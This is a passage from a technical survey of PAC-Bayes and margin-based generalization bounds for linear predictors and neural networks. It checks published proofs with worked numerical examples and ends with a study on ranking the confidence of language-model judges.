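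Theorem 3 of the paper is the bound for linear predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and inputs of length at most 1. The proof has four steps:

1. Fix θ = √(8 ln m). Given w and γ, multiply the weights by θ/γ, which turns every margin above γ into a margin above θ without changing any prediction.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to the rescaled weights. The change in the output is 1-sub-Gaussian, so ε = e^(−θ²/8) = 1/m.
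3. Let the prior be the same Gaussian centred at zero. Then κ ≤ θ²/(2γ²) = (4/γ²) ln m.
4. Insert both values into Theorem 1. Neither θ nor ε depends on the data, so a single application covers every w and every γ, without a grid.

If all training margins exceed γ, the result is

L_0(w) ≤ ( 4(1 + 1/γ²) ln m + ln(1/δ) ) / m ≤ ( (8/γ²) ln m + ln(1/δ) ) / m

In the example with γ = 0.5 and m = 10,000, the simplified formula on the right gives 0.030 and the one before it gives 0.019. Using the sharper term ε(2 + ln(1/ε)) gives 0.016.

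When some training margins are small, the binary inequality can be loosened to

L_0(w) ≤ L̂_γ(w) + √( L̂_γ(w) · Δ/m ) + (Δ + √Δ + 2)/m, with Δ = 2 ln(2/δ) + (9/γ²) ln m

At a training margin loss of 5 per cent, this formula gives 12.7 per cent in the same example, and solving the binary inequality directly gives 9.8 per cent. Because the bound holds for every γ at once, one can try each observed margin as γ and keep the lowest bound.

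Biggs and Guedj say that, to their knowledge, these are the tightest explicitly stated bounds for the problem. A bound that has to be solved numerically can still be tighter. At γ = 0.25 and m = 10,000, Biggs and Guedj's simplified hard-margin formula gives 11.8 per cent, while Langford and Shawe-Taylor's three-margin inequality, solved numerically, gave 3.8 per cent in the earlier table. But the newer formula shows how the bound depends on m and γ, and it removes the margin-free term of order √(ln m/m) that weakened McAllester's explicit version.

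The logarithm comes from making ε shrink with m. If the noise level depended only on γ, ε would stay the same as m grew. Lemire Paquin and colleagues find this fault in a 2020 bound by Banerjee, Chen and Zhou, whose failure term depends on the margin but not on the number of examples. In Theorem 3 the noise, measured on the original scale of w, is γ/√(8 ln m). This shrinks very slowly as m grows, so the KL divergence rises only in proportion to ln m.

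### Why ε = 0 brings the dimension back

Theorem 2 of Biggs and Guedj shows that, for linear predictors, no choice of prior or noise can meet the uniform condition without a dependence on the dimension. For any prior, some w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 has a κ of order n or more when ε = 0.

The theorem applies to the general lemma because the lemma's proof discards every harmful draw. The restricted posterior is then a (γ, 0)-approximation of w, meaning that all of its predictors stay within γ/2 of w on every input. For linear predictors on the unit ball, its weight vectors all lie in a ball of radius γ/2 around w. Any posterior confined to a region has a KL divergence from the prior P of at least ln(1/P(region)), so an upper limit on the probability P can give to such a ball yields a lower bound on the KL divergence.

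It can't give much to all of them. Draw w uniformly from the unit ball. The chance that w lands within γ/2 of any particular vector v is at most (γ/2)^n, since volume in n dimensions scales as the nth power of the radius. Averaged over w, the prior probability of the ball around w is therefore at most (γ/2)^n, and for at least one w it is no higher than this average. For that w,

κ ≥ n ln(2/γ)

The printed proof reaches the same order by a different argument. It treats the uniform distribution on a slightly larger ball as the best prior, but a suitable Gaussian does better, so the proof's constant is not reliable. With n = 1,000 and γ = 0.5, the averaging argument gives 1,386. The wider Gaussian prior in the table achieved about 1,430 for every w of length 1, so there is hardly any room for improvement under the uniform condition.

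The case ε = 0 also connects PAC-Bayes to covering numbers. Suppose a finite set of predictors, called a net, contains for every w a member whose margins are within γ/2 of those of w on every example. Let the prior be uniform over the net, and let the posterior be a point mass on the member closest to w. Then

κ ≤ ln(number of predictors in the net)

and Theorem 1 reduces to a union bound over the net. A net for the unit ball of weight vectors needs at least (2/γ)^n members, again by comparing volumes, so its logarithm is also at least n ln(2/γ). Covering-number proofs can avoid the dimension if their nets only have to match the outputs on the training inputs, as in the network bound of Bartlett and colleagues.

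### How close the linear bound is to the best possible

A year before Biggs and Guedj, *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) proved a bound of the same order without PAC-Bayes, though it did not give explicit overall constants. The proof projects w and the inputs at random into about 240 ln m/γ² dimensions, then randomly rounds the projected w to a grid point. For any one input, the probability that this changes the output by at least half the margin is of order 1/m². The grid has few enough points for a union bound. This is again pointwise stability, because the random projection may badly distort the outputs on some inputs, as long as any given input is unlikely to be among them.

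They also prove a lower bound. Suppose γ is below some constant, inputs have length at most 1, and m is at least (1/γ²)^1.001. For every τ between 0 and 1, there is a distribution for which, with constant probability over the training set, some w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 has a training margin loss of at most τ and

L_0(w) ≥ L̂_γ(w) + Ω( ln m/(γ²m) + √( τ ln(1/τ)/(γ²m) ) )

where Ω means "at least a constant times".

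For τ = 0, a small version of their construction shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose there are 2,000 equally likely inputs, all labelled +1. Input i has the value 1/√2 in coordinate i and in one extra coordinate shared by all inputs, and zeros elsewhere. In most training sets of 10,000 examples, at least 12 of the inputs never appear. Let w have 0.1 · √2 in the shared coordinate, −0.2 · √2 in the coordinates of 12 unseen inputs, and zeros elsewhere. Its length is just under 1. Its margin is 0.1 on every training example but −0.1 on those 12 inputs, so its true error is 0.6 per cent.

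The logarithm appears because a sample of m examples can miss some inputs even when there are only about m/ln m possible inputs. Each unseen input then has a probability of about ln m/m, and the limit on the length of w allows about 1/γ² mistakes. But for γ = 0.1, the simplified hard-margin formula gives 74 per cent, more than 100 times the error in this example, so "tight" in these results refers only to the order of growth.

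In that sense, the upper and lower bounds match when there are no margin errors or when the margin loss is below some fixed negative power of m. When the margin loss stays above a constant, the lower bound matches Bartlett and Mendelson's older Rademacher bound, whose extra term is of order 1/(γ√m). The bound in Theorem 3 is then too large by a factor of about √(ln m). Between these cases, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √( ln m / ln(1/L̂_γ) ).

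*Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) closed the gap with an upper bound that matches the lower bound throughout. The earlier proof adds the full change in error that random rounding causes on the training set to the full change it causes on the distribution. Larsen and Schalburg notice that rounding changes both errors by similar amounts, so most of the change cancels. Theorem 1 of Biggs and Guedj adds ε on both sides without this cancellation.

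The lower bound limits guarantees that cover every w, and the bad w in the example is not one that a sensible algorithm would choose. A support vector machine trained on the same data would put positive weight on the shared coordinate and none on the coordinates of unseen inputs, so it would make no mistakes at all. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, prove that whenever the training data are separable with margin γ, the separator that the support vector machine returns satisfies

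L_0(w) = O( 1/(γ²m) + ln(1/δ)/m )

with no ln m. Their proof uses the fact that deleting training examples other than a small selected set leaves the result unchanged. No algorithm can do better in general, since Grønlund and colleagues show that every learning algorithm has some distribution on which its error is of order 1/(γ²m) with probability at least 1/100, even though a separator with margin γ exists.

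### The bound for deep ReLU networks

Biggs and Guedj also apply their method to the ReLU networks of the previous section. In the notation used there, their Theorem 6 states that

L_0(f_w) ≤ L̂_γ(f_w) + O( √( (h ln(mdh) · (B²∏‖W_i‖₂²/γ²) · Σ ‖W_i − W_i⁰‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂² + A) / m ) )

A = ln(1/δ) + d ln ln W*

The W_i⁰ are reference matrices chosen without the training data, such as the initial weights. The theorem holds for all margins at once, but only for networks whose layers all have spectral norm at most W*, a limit fixed in advance. This limit is unnecessary if the reference matrices are zero, because rescaling the layers then doesn't change the bound.

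Each layer has its own noise level, chosen from a grid, so the proof works without giving all the layers the same spectral norm. That makes it easier to measure the weights from a non-zero reference point. The bound also has a factor of √(ln m) where the theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues has a factor of d, ignoring smaller logarithmic terms.

However, the printed proof does not support the better dependence on depth. Like the earlier proof, it uses Lemma 2 of Neyshabur and colleagues, which adds up the effect of the noise over the layers. To keep the total change in the output below γ/4, the proof requires

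‖U_i‖₂ ≤ γ‖W_i‖₂ / (4e dB∏‖W_j‖₂)

in every layer. When it inserts this limit into Tropp's inequality for Gaussian matrices, the d in the denominator goes missing. Restoring it puts d² back into the numerator of the bound, where ln(mdh) now takes the place of ln(dh).

For the previous section's three-layer network with 60,000 examples, the printed formula gives a KL divergence of 47 million, or 427 million with d restored, and the original proof gives 181 million. All three figures make the bound vacuous, even though they leave out the effect of rounding to a grid.

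The proof also gains nothing from the pointwise condition. A limit on the spectral norm of the noise protects every input at once, so draws within that limit already satisfy the uniform condition. Under the pointwise condition, the noise must stay within the limit with probability 1 − 2/m instead of one half, which produces the ln m. A network bound can benefit from the weaker condition only if it measures the noise's effect at a given input, and Nagarajan and Kolter state their noise condition in that form.

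## Checking stability on the training data and extending it to unseen data

The network bounds contain products of spectral norms because they assume the worst case for unseen inputs. On real inputs, layer outputs are much smaller than these products allow. Nagarajan and Kolter trained an 11-layer network with 1,280 units per layer on MNIST, and its weight matrices had spectral norms of about 2. The product of these norms allows the tenth layer's output to have a length of about 10,000, but the actual length on the training images was at least 100 times smaller.

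Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the limits that hold on the training set also hold, up to a factor of 2, on most unseen inputs. This needs a proof because measurements on the training set do not cover unseen inputs, and assuming that the limits hold there would assume part of what we want to prove.

### A margin theorem with two extra terms

They describe a network's behaviour on an example by a list of numbers ρ_1, ρ_2, …, which they call properties. The margin is one, and the length of a layer's output can be turned into another by subtracting it from a limit. Each property has a tolerance Δ_r > 0, fixed in advance. The network w is stable at an example (x, y) if

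Pr_u( |ρ_r(w + u, x, y) − ρ_r(w, x, y)| > Δ_r/2 for some r ) ≤ 1/√m

This is the pointwise condition with ε = 1/√m, extended to several properties. Let μ̂ be the share of training examples at which w is not stable, and μ the probability that w is not stable at a fresh example. Their Theorem C.1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every w satisfies

Pr( some ρ_r < 0 ) ≤ p̂ + μ̂ + μ + 2√( (2KL(w + u‖P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1) ) + 2/√(m − 1)

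where p̂ is the share of training examples on which some ρ_r is below Δ_r. If the margin is the only property and its tolerance is γ, the left side is the true error and p̂ is the training margin loss, apart from ties.

The proof repeats the three-margin argument but replaces the margin loss at γ/2 with the event that some property of w + u is below half its tolerance. Harmful noise at stable examples adds about 1/√m to each side, and the examples where w is not stable add μ̂ and μ.

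Unstable examples no longer invalidate the bound, because we count them as errors. We can bound μ̂ from the training data, but μ is an unknown error rate of a trained network, just like L_0. A PAC-Bayes theorem for μ would bound it only for the noisy network, and extending that bound to w would again require stability on unseen data.

### Generalising one layer at a time

We can avoid this circularity by starting with the first layer. A unit's pre-activation is the value it computes before the ReLU. Noise in the first weight matrix changes a first-layer pre-activation by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ‖x‖, whatever the weights are. The first layer is therefore stable on every input of bounded length, and μ is zero for its properties. If all first-layer pre-activations on the training set are at least g from zero, then by Theorem C.1, few unseen examples have a first-layer pre-activation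 within g/2 of zero. On the remaining examples, sufficiently small noise cannot switch any first-layer unit on or off. This makes the second layer stable on those examples, so we can apply the theorem to it, and so on up to the output.

In general, we divide the properties into R ordered sets and add a final set that contains only the margin. Whenever all properties in the earlier sets are positive at an example, the probability that the noise moves some property in the next set by more than half its tolerance, while the earlier sets stay within theirs, must be at most 1/((R + 1)√m).

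Let p_r be the probability that a fresh example has a negative property in one of the first r sets. If the first r − 1 sets are positive at an example, the network is stable there with respect to the first r sets, so μ is at most p_{r−1}. If every training example also satisfies ρ > Δ for all these properties, then p̂ and μ̂ are zero, and

p_r ≤ p_{r−1} + G

where G stands for the last two terms of Theorem C.1. The final step adds the training margin loss. Theorem 3.1 of the paper collects the steps. Let σ be the largest noise level that meets the requirement above. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w that satisfies the first R sets of conditions on all training examples has

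L_0(w) ≤ L̂_γ(w) + Õ( R√( (2KL(w + u‖P) + ln(2mR/δ)) / (m − 1) ) )

The factor R loosens the bound considerably. A ReLU network with eight layers needs about 30 sets. With m = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, 30G is about 1.3 even when the KL divergence is zero.

However, the theorem also holds without this factor. Take a fresh example with a negative property, and look at the first set that contains one. All earlier sets are positive, so the network is stable there with respect to every set up to and including this one. In all but a share 1/√m of the draws, the negative property therefore stays below half its tolerance. This is true whichever set comes first, so a single application of the PAC-Bayes theorem to all the sets together is enough:

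L_0(w) ≤ L̂_γ(w) + 2√( (2KL(w + u‖P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1) ) + 2/√(m − 1)

With a KL divergence of zero, the added terms are now 0.04 instead of 1.3.

### The bound for ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, Nagarajan and Kolter use the length of each layer's output, the absolute values of its pre-activations, and two norms of its Jacobians. The Jacobian from layer j to layer i describes how a small change in layer j affects layer i on a given input. It is the product of the weight matrices between the two layers, with the weights from inactive units set to zero.

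As long as the noise does not switch any unit, it passes through the network linearly. Suppose we add the noise one matrix at a time. The noise in W_j then changes the pre-activation of unit k in layer i by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation

σ · ‖row k of the Jacobian from j to i‖ · ‖output of layer j − 1‖

We can measure both norms on the training set, and neither requires multiplying spectral norms.

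The difference can be large. In the earlier three-layer network with spectral norms of 1 and γ = 0.5, if all units in a layer have incoming weights of the same length and no unit switches, the noise changes each score by a roughly Gaussian amount with standard deviation of about 1.2σ. For m = 60,000, all 100 scores then stay within 5.6σ of their original values with probability 1 − 1/√m, whereas the argument from spectral norms only bounds the change by 307σ. Keeping the scores within γ/4 would now need a KL divergence of about 60,000 instead of 1.35 billion, which is still too large for 60,000 examples.

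Theorem 4.1, in its short form, states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every w satisfies

L_0(f_w) ≤ L̂_γ(f_w) + Õ( d‖w − w⁰‖ / (σ√m) )

where w⁰ is the random initial weight vector and 1/σ is of order √h times the largest of five terms, up to logarithms. Each of the four kinds of property contributes one term, and the margin contributes the fifth. The margin and pre-activation terms are, up to constants,

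T_margin = Σ_j r_{d/j} a_{j−1} / (√h γ)

T_pre = max_i Σ_{j≤i} r_{i/j} a_{j−1} / (√h g_i)

Here a_j is the largest length of layer j's output on the training set, r_{i/j} is the largest row length of the Jacobian from layer j to layer i, and g_i is the smallest absolute pre-activation in layer i.

Since the tolerances must be fixed before seeing the data, the proof takes a union bound over a grid of values for each of up to 4d² constants. At depth d = 8, there are up to 256 constants, and ten grid values for each would add about 590 to the logarithm in the bound. Nagarajan and Kolter omit this term from the short form of the bound because it does not change the asymptotic order.

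The main obstacle is g_i, because a single pre-activation near zero, in any unit on any training example, forces σ to be tiny. The three-layer network has 200 hidden units, so 60,000 examples produce 12 million pre-activations. If these were Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, the smallest in magnitude would be around 10⁻⁸. Keeping the noise below a quarter of that would raise the KL divergence from 60,000 to about 10²⁰.

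### Experiments on MNIST

Nagarajan and Kolter computed these terms for networks of width 40 and varying depth d. They trained the networks on 4,096 MNIST images until at least 99 per cent of the images had a margin of 10. The terms other than T_pre were mostly between 1 and 100 and grew roughly as 1.57^d. The corresponding term in the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, dB∏‖W_i‖₂/γ, reached 10³ to 10⁵ and grew as 2.15^d.

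At moderate depths, T_pre made the full bound orders of magnitude larger than the earlier bounds. But the new bound grows more slowly with depth, a difference that amounts to a factor of about 540 over 20 extra layers, and at depth 28 it was smaller than the bounds of Neyshabur and colleagues and Bartlett and colleagues. However, Nagarajan and Kolter trained the depth-28 networks differently. Stochastic gradient descent was unstable at this depth, so they used the Adam optimiser instead and stopped at 95 per cent training accuracy. The comparisons also leave out the number of training examples and some logarithms, so they show which bound is smaller but do not give guaranteed error rates.

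They recomputed T_pre in two ways to see how much it depends on a few extreme values. Leaving out the 5 per cent of training images with the smallest pre-activations reduced it to about 10⁴. Ignoring the half of the units in each layer with the smallest pre-activations on each image reduced it to about 10². Both changes lowered the overall bound by orders of magnitude, and at larger depths the 5 per cent version was smaller than all the valid bounds. Neither version is a valid bound, because the noise may switch units that the calculation ignores.

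We can easily repair the 5 per cent version with the single-application proof above by counting the omitted images as errors. This adds 0.05 to the bound, provided that we omit the same images for every layer. In the original proof, we would have to add 0.05 at each of the R steps. The other version can't be repaired this way, because every image has units that the noise might switch.

The problem gets worse in wider networks. At 1,280 units per layer, the smallest pre-activation was so close to zero that the computer rounded it to zero, which left T_pre undefined.

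### Compression bounds cover a modified network

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, also used stability on the training data. They injected Gaussian noise into VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, and found that it faded quickly as it passed through later layers. A network that tolerates such noise should also tolerate less precise weights. Their algorithm fixes k random matrices with entries ±1 in advance, stores only the inner products of a weight matrix with them, and reconstructs an approximate matrix from these k numbers. Suppose that the compressed network g has q parameters with r possible values each, and that its scores stay within γ/2 of those of the original network f on the training set. Then, with high probability,

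L_0(g) ≤ L̂_γ(f) + O( √(q ln r / m) )

(The paper allows a difference of γ, but two scores can move in opposite directions.) The value of q depends on how well each layer transmits real inputs compared with noise. Leaving out depth, constants and logarithms, Arora and colleagues counted about 23,000 effective parameters in the twelfth layer of VGG-19, which has 2.4 million weights. The method did not help in the sixth layer, which had 3.5 million effective parameters but only 590,000 weights. Their conditions limit the overall effect of units switching on or off but don't forbid every switch, so a few tiny pre-activations do little harm. But the guarantee covers g, which may disagree with f on unseen inputs. They suggested showing that the stability conditions hold on the whole domain, and left this to future work. Nagarajan and Kolter's induction supplies a version of this step for most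 unseen inputs, but requires the stronger condition on pre-activations.

### Avoiding the smallest pre-activation

A pre-activation near zero is a problem because the slope of the ReLU jumps at zero. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, avoid this by using smooth activation functions. They modify the loss so that it rises towards 1 when the size of a layer's output or a Jacobian exceeds the largest value seen in training. This change leaves the training loss unchanged and never lowers the loss on unseen inputs. It also keeps the loss from changing abruptly anywhere, so they can bound its complexity with covering numbers. The resulting bound is polynomial in depth and in the measured norms, with an additional Jacobian factor. For ReLU networks, however, their method again depends on the inverse of the pre-activations.

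Later the same year, Wei and Ma (2019) removed this dependence in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* by redefining the margin. They perturb the output of every layer at once and measure each perturbation relative to the length of that layer's input. The all-layer margin M(x, y) is the smallest combined size of the perturbations that make the network misclassify x, or zero if the network already misclassifies x. For a linear classifier with inputs of length 1, this is the ordinary margin.

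If we replace each layer f_i by another function g_i, the all-layer margin changes by at most

√( Σ ‖f_i − g_i‖² )

where the norm is the largest difference between the two layers' outputs relative to the length of the input. The reason is that we can treat the replacement itself as a perturbation. The complexities of the layers therefore add up instead of multiplying, and it does not matter whether any units switch. For networks with no training errors, this gives

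L_0(f_w) ≤ Õ( (Σ C_i/√m) · √(average of 1/M(x, y)² over the training set) )

up to lower-order terms, where C_i depends on the norms of W_i. The bound applies to ReLU networks, but Wei and Ma have no formula that bounds their all-layer margin from below without bringing back the pre-activations or the product of norms. Searching for a damaging perturbation by gradient ascent doesn't solve this. Any perturbation it finds shows that the margin is at most a certain size, while a guarantee needs to know that it is at least a certain size. The search is still useful in training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it reduced the validation error of one network from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent.

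*Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) takes another route, using compression to extend the bounds of Arora and colleagues to the original, uncompressed network. Neither this result nor the all-layer margin removes the assumption from the PAC-Bayes argument, and Nagarajan's 2021 thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, still lists removing it as the most important direction for future work.

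## Noise shaped to the network

If every weight in a network gets the same amount of noise, the most sensitive weights limit the noise in all the others, including weights that hardly affect the output. Yi and colleagues let the noise differ between weights and look for the choice with the smallest KL divergence.

### The best shape for the noise

Let the noise u be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance σ²R. The diagonal entries of R set the variance for each weight, and the other entries allow noise in different weights to be correlated. The prior is still centred at zero with standard deviation σ for every weight. For N weights, the KL divergence is

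KL = ½( ‖w‖²/σ² + Tr(R) − ln det R − N )

where Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries.

The perturbation condition enters through a sensitivity matrix A, chosen so that

|f_{w+u}(x)[j] − f_w(x)[j]| ≤ ‖Au‖ for every input x and every class j

It is then enough that ‖Au‖ is below γ/4 at least half of the time. This is easier to check than a limit on spectral norms, because ‖Au‖ is the length of a Gaussian vector, whatever R is. The mean of ‖Au‖² is σ²Tr(ARAᵀ). Yi and colleagues show that ‖Au‖² is at most c times its mean with probability at least one half, where c = 1 + 2 ln 2 + √(4 ln 2) ≈ 4.05. (Markov's inequality gives c = 2, which is better.) The condition therefore holds if

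1/σ² = (16c/γ²) Tr(ARAᵀ)

Write η² for 16c‖w‖²/γ². Inserting this σ into the KL divergence gives

KL = ½( η²Tr(ARAᵀ) + Tr(R) − ln det R − N )

This is a convex function of R, and setting its derivative to zero gives

R = (I + η²AᵀA)⁻¹

With this R, the two traces add up to N, so

KL = ½ ln det(I + η²AᵀA) = ½ Σ ln(1 + η²a_i²)

where the a_i are the singular values of A, which measure the sensitivity in N perpendicular directions. In a direction with a_i = 0, the noise is as wide as the prior and adds nothing to the KL divergence. In a sensitive direction the noise is much narrower than the prior, but the cost grows only with the logarithm of the sensitivity. R may depend on the trained weights, but the prior shares σ, so σ still has to come from a grid.

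### Two weights, one ten times as sensitive

Take the linear predictor w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with inputs that fill the ellipse (x₁/10)² + x₂² ≤ 1. The most that noise can change the output is √((10u₁)² + u₂²), so A is diagonal with entries 10 and 1. For ‖w‖ = 1 and γ = 2, we get:

| Noise and prior | Noise in w₁ | Noise in w₂ | Width of prior | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise, prior of the same width | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 818 |
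| Equal noise, wider prior | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.71 | 6.7 |
| Shaped noise, wider prior | 0.018 | 0.173 | 0.72 | 5.1 |

The shaped noise is about ten times smaller in the sensitive weight, w₁, than in w₂, so both weights contribute about equally to the change in the output. w₁ has a little less noise than it would if both weights had equal noise, and w₂ has seven times as much.

Nearly all the reduction from 818 comes from widening the prior, which doesn't require shaped noise. Shaping the noise saves only 1.6, or 0.8 per weight, but the same saving per weight would total 800,000 in a network with a million weights.

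Shaping the noise helps most when the output is insensitive to most directions. Suppose only 1,000 of a million directions affect the output, and η²a_i² is a million in each of those 1,000. Equal noise with the best prior width then has a KL divergence of about 3.5 million, compared with about 6,900 for shaped noise. The question is whether one can prove that a real network has so few sensitive directions.

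### The diagonal design

Yi and colleagues first choose a multiple of the identity for each layer:

A_l = e√d · B ∏_{i≠l}‖W_i‖₂ · I

This satisfies the requirement on A by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and Lemma 2 of Neyshabur and colleagues. The resulting bound has the same form as the 2017 theorem's, but with d²h² in place of d²h ln(dh).

The extra factor of h comes from measuring the noise by its Frobenius norm, which is about σh, instead of its spectral norm, which is about 2σ√h. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is looser for wide networks, but describe it as tighter for deep ones because it has no ln d. However, their h² is smaller than h ln(dh) only if d is greater than e^h/h, which is more than 2,200 layers at a width of 10.

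The noise in this design also isn't really shaped, because every weight gets the same amount. The proof first rescales the layers to a common spectral norm, which makes all the A_l equal and R a multiple of the identity.

The printed proof also loses the benefit of the optimal R. When choosing σ, it replaces Tr(ARAᵀ) with the larger Tr(AAᵀ), as if R were the identity. Once σ is fixed, R affects the bound only through Tr(R) − ln det R − N, which is zero for R = I and positive for any other R. The "optimal" R therefore gives a slightly worse bound than the identity. In the two-weight example, it would raise the KL divergence from 818 to 823. The proof for the low-rank design below has the same problem.

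For the earlier three-layer network with 30,000 weights, the printed choice of σ gives a KL divergence of about 38 billion, compared with 1.35 billion from the 2017 proof. Using the optimal R in the choice of σ as well reduces it to about 191,000. This reduction again comes from a wider prior, since the equal noise of the 2017 proof gives about 171,000 with the best prior width. That is 5.7 per weight, so the bound now grows roughly with the number of weights, which norm-based bounds were meant to avoid. The general lemma would still need almost 3 million examples to give a bound below 1.

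Yi and colleagues also adapt the diagonal design to residual networks, replacing each ‖W_l‖₂ in the product by ‖W_l‖₂ + 1. Their bound does not support their claim that skip connections prevent errors from growing exponentially with depth. For the same weights, its product is always larger than the one for an ordinary network. With ten layers of spectral norm 1, the squared product is about a million instead of 1. The proof also assumes that all layers have the same norm, but rescaling the layers of a residual network to make their norms equal can change its predictions.

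### The low-rank design and its gap

A network with k classes has only k outputs, so to first order each layer has at most k directions in which noise can change the scores on a given input. Yi and colleagues use this to replace h² with k in the diagonal bound. Let J_l(x), with k rows and h² columns, be the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the weights of layer l. A_l has the value √d · B∏_{i≠l}‖W_i‖₂ in the k directions to which J_l(x) responds and zero elsewhere. Its squared entries then sum to k times the square of that value, instead of h² times, and the numerator of the bound becomes d²k · B²Φ/γ². Yi and colleagues call this strictly tighter than the 2017 bound when k is at most h.

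The proof does not establish this bound. It expands the change in the scores as

f_{w+u}(x) − f_w(x) = Σ J_l(x)u_l + remainder

and drops the remainder in the next line. The perturbation condition concerns noise of a definite size, for which the remainder need not be negligible. Consider a network with input 1, two hidden units and one output. Let the first-layer weights be (1, 0) and the second-layer weights also be (1, 0), so the output is 1. Now add t > 0 to the second weight in each layer. Neither change has a first-order effect, so ‖Au‖ is zero, but the output rises to 1 + t². Multiplying A by a larger constant can't fix this, because zero times any constant is still zero.

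The other problem is that J_l(x) depends on x, whereas the condition requires a single A for every input. Yi and colleagues replace the length of x with its upper limit B, which bounds the size of the Jacobian but doesn't account for its direction. For example, the Jacobian of the linear predictor w·x is x, so an A built from one input is insensitive to noise perpendicular to that input, even though the same noise can greatly change the output on another input. To cover the whole ball of inputs, A must be sensitive to all n directions, and the factor k = 1 becomes n.

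No choice of A can avoid this. The low-rank design would make the KL divergence independent of n, but Biggs and Guedj's lower bound for the uniform condition rules that out.

The number of classes, k, could still replace h² under the pointwise condition. For one fixed input and equal noise, the mean of ‖J_l(x)u_l‖² is σ²‖J_l(x)‖_F², which is at most kσ²‖J_l(x)‖₂². This bound holds for each input separately, so the directions that affect the output may differ between inputs. The proof would then need noise that is harmless with probability close to 1, and a bound on the remainder that includes the effect of ReLU units the noise switches on or off. Nagarajan and Kolter met this difficulty with small pre-activations.

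### Shared weights in convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of its input. If the filter wraps around at the edges, each row of W_l is a shifted copy of the filter w_l, so ‖W_l‖_F² = h‖w_l‖². Adding noise to the filter instead of the full matrix therefore reduces the squared length in the KL divergence by a factor of h. The spectral norm of the noise matrix is about σ√(h ln h), not much larger than it would be if the entries were independent, so most of the saving remains. One can prove this with Lemma 2, without a Jacobian.

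Yi and colleagues instead use the Fourier transform, which turns such a matrix into a diagonal one. But they then apply the ReLU to the transformed values, which is not equivalent to applying it to the original ones, and they mark this step as approximate. Their theorem also has a scaling error. Its formula gives the identity matrix a spectral norm of 1/√h instead of 1, which makes the product of squared norms 10,000 times too small in a three-layer network of width 100.

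### Inputs that an adversary can change

An adversary may alter an input slightly to cause a mistake. The robust error is the probability that some input within distance r of a fresh example leads to a wrong prediction. The worst input can jump when the weights change, so the scores of w and w + u, each on its own worst input, may differ greatly even if the noise u is tiny. This complicates the obvious extension of the perturbation condition, which compares these scores. Farnia, Zhang and Tse had to assume in 2018 that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is never close to zero, and their bound becomes infinite without this assumption.

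Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, compare the smallest margins instead of the scores. Suppose the noise changes the margin by less than γ/2 at every input within distance r of x. At the point where w has its smallest margin, the margin of w + u is less than γ/2 larger, so the smallest margin of w + u is also less than γ/2 above that of w. The same argument works with w and w + u exchanged. It doesn't matter whether the two minima occur at the same input. The rest of the proof is unchanged, except that inputs can now have length B + r, and

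robust error ≤ robust margin loss on the training set + O( √( (d²h ln(dh) · (B + r)²Φ/γ² + ln(dm/δ)) / m ) )

(As in the 2017 theorem, the printed version also divides the last logarithm by γ².) If r is a tenth of B, the KL divergence rises by only 21 per cent. An adversary who can change every pixel separately raises it more, because a change of up to s in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can have a length of 55s, which replaces r.

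The uniform condition is useful here because it covers every input the adversary could choose. The pointwise condition would not be enough, since the adversary could look for an input on which a particular draw of the noise does harm.

Xiao and colleagues also ask why robust accuracy carries over so poorly to new data. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with VGG networks, the gap between training and test error was 9 percentage points after standard training, while the gap in robust error after adversarial training was 51 points. The bounds rose from 1.3 billion to 60 billion, and the researchers suggest that the larger weight norms of adversarially trained networks help explain the wider gap. The bounds and the gap do rise together, but bounds in the billions are weak evidence about the cause of a 51-point gap.

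### Networks that classify graphs

In a graph convolutional network, every layer mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours before applying the weights. If G is the mixing matrix and H_{l−1} holds the node features, the next layer computes φ(G H_{l−1} W_l), and the last layer averages over all nodes. Noise in the weights also passes through G, so in the earlier extension of Lemma 2, the limit on the possible change in the output gains a factor of ‖G‖₂^{d−1}. For the most common choice of G, which normalises by the number of neighbours, ‖G‖₂ is 1, so the bound does not depend on the graph's structure.

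*Topology-Aware PAC-Bayesian Generalization Analysis for Graph Neural Networks* (April 2026) applies the low-rank design to these networks. With 1 for the vector of ones, the numerator becomes

d²k · (‖G^{d−1}1‖²/number of nodes) · B²Φ/γ²

The new factor measures how much of a constant signal remains after d − 1 rounds of mixing. With the common choice of G, it is 1 if all nodes have the same number of neighbours and smaller otherwise, though often only slightly. For a star with one centre and nine outer nodes, it is 0.90 at d = 3. Each training example is a different graph with its own G, so a bound that covers all of them needs the largest factor, which is 1 if any of the graphs is a ring.

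Most of the claimed improvement therefore comes from replacing h ln(dh) with k, which again relies on dropping the remainder. The paper even states a perturbation bound for noise of any size, but this bound fails for a graph with a single node and two weights of 1. With input 1, adding 1 to both weights raises the output from 1 to 4, a change of 3, while the stated bound allows only 2.

### Ranking the judgements of language models

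Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better, and want to rely on its judgement only when its confidence is high enough. This works if higher-confidence judgements agree with human judgements more often. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (May 2026) trains a small ReLU network to produce a confidence score between 0 and 1. The network's inputs are the probabilities the judge assigns to one of the answers when the prompt contains different sets of example judgements.

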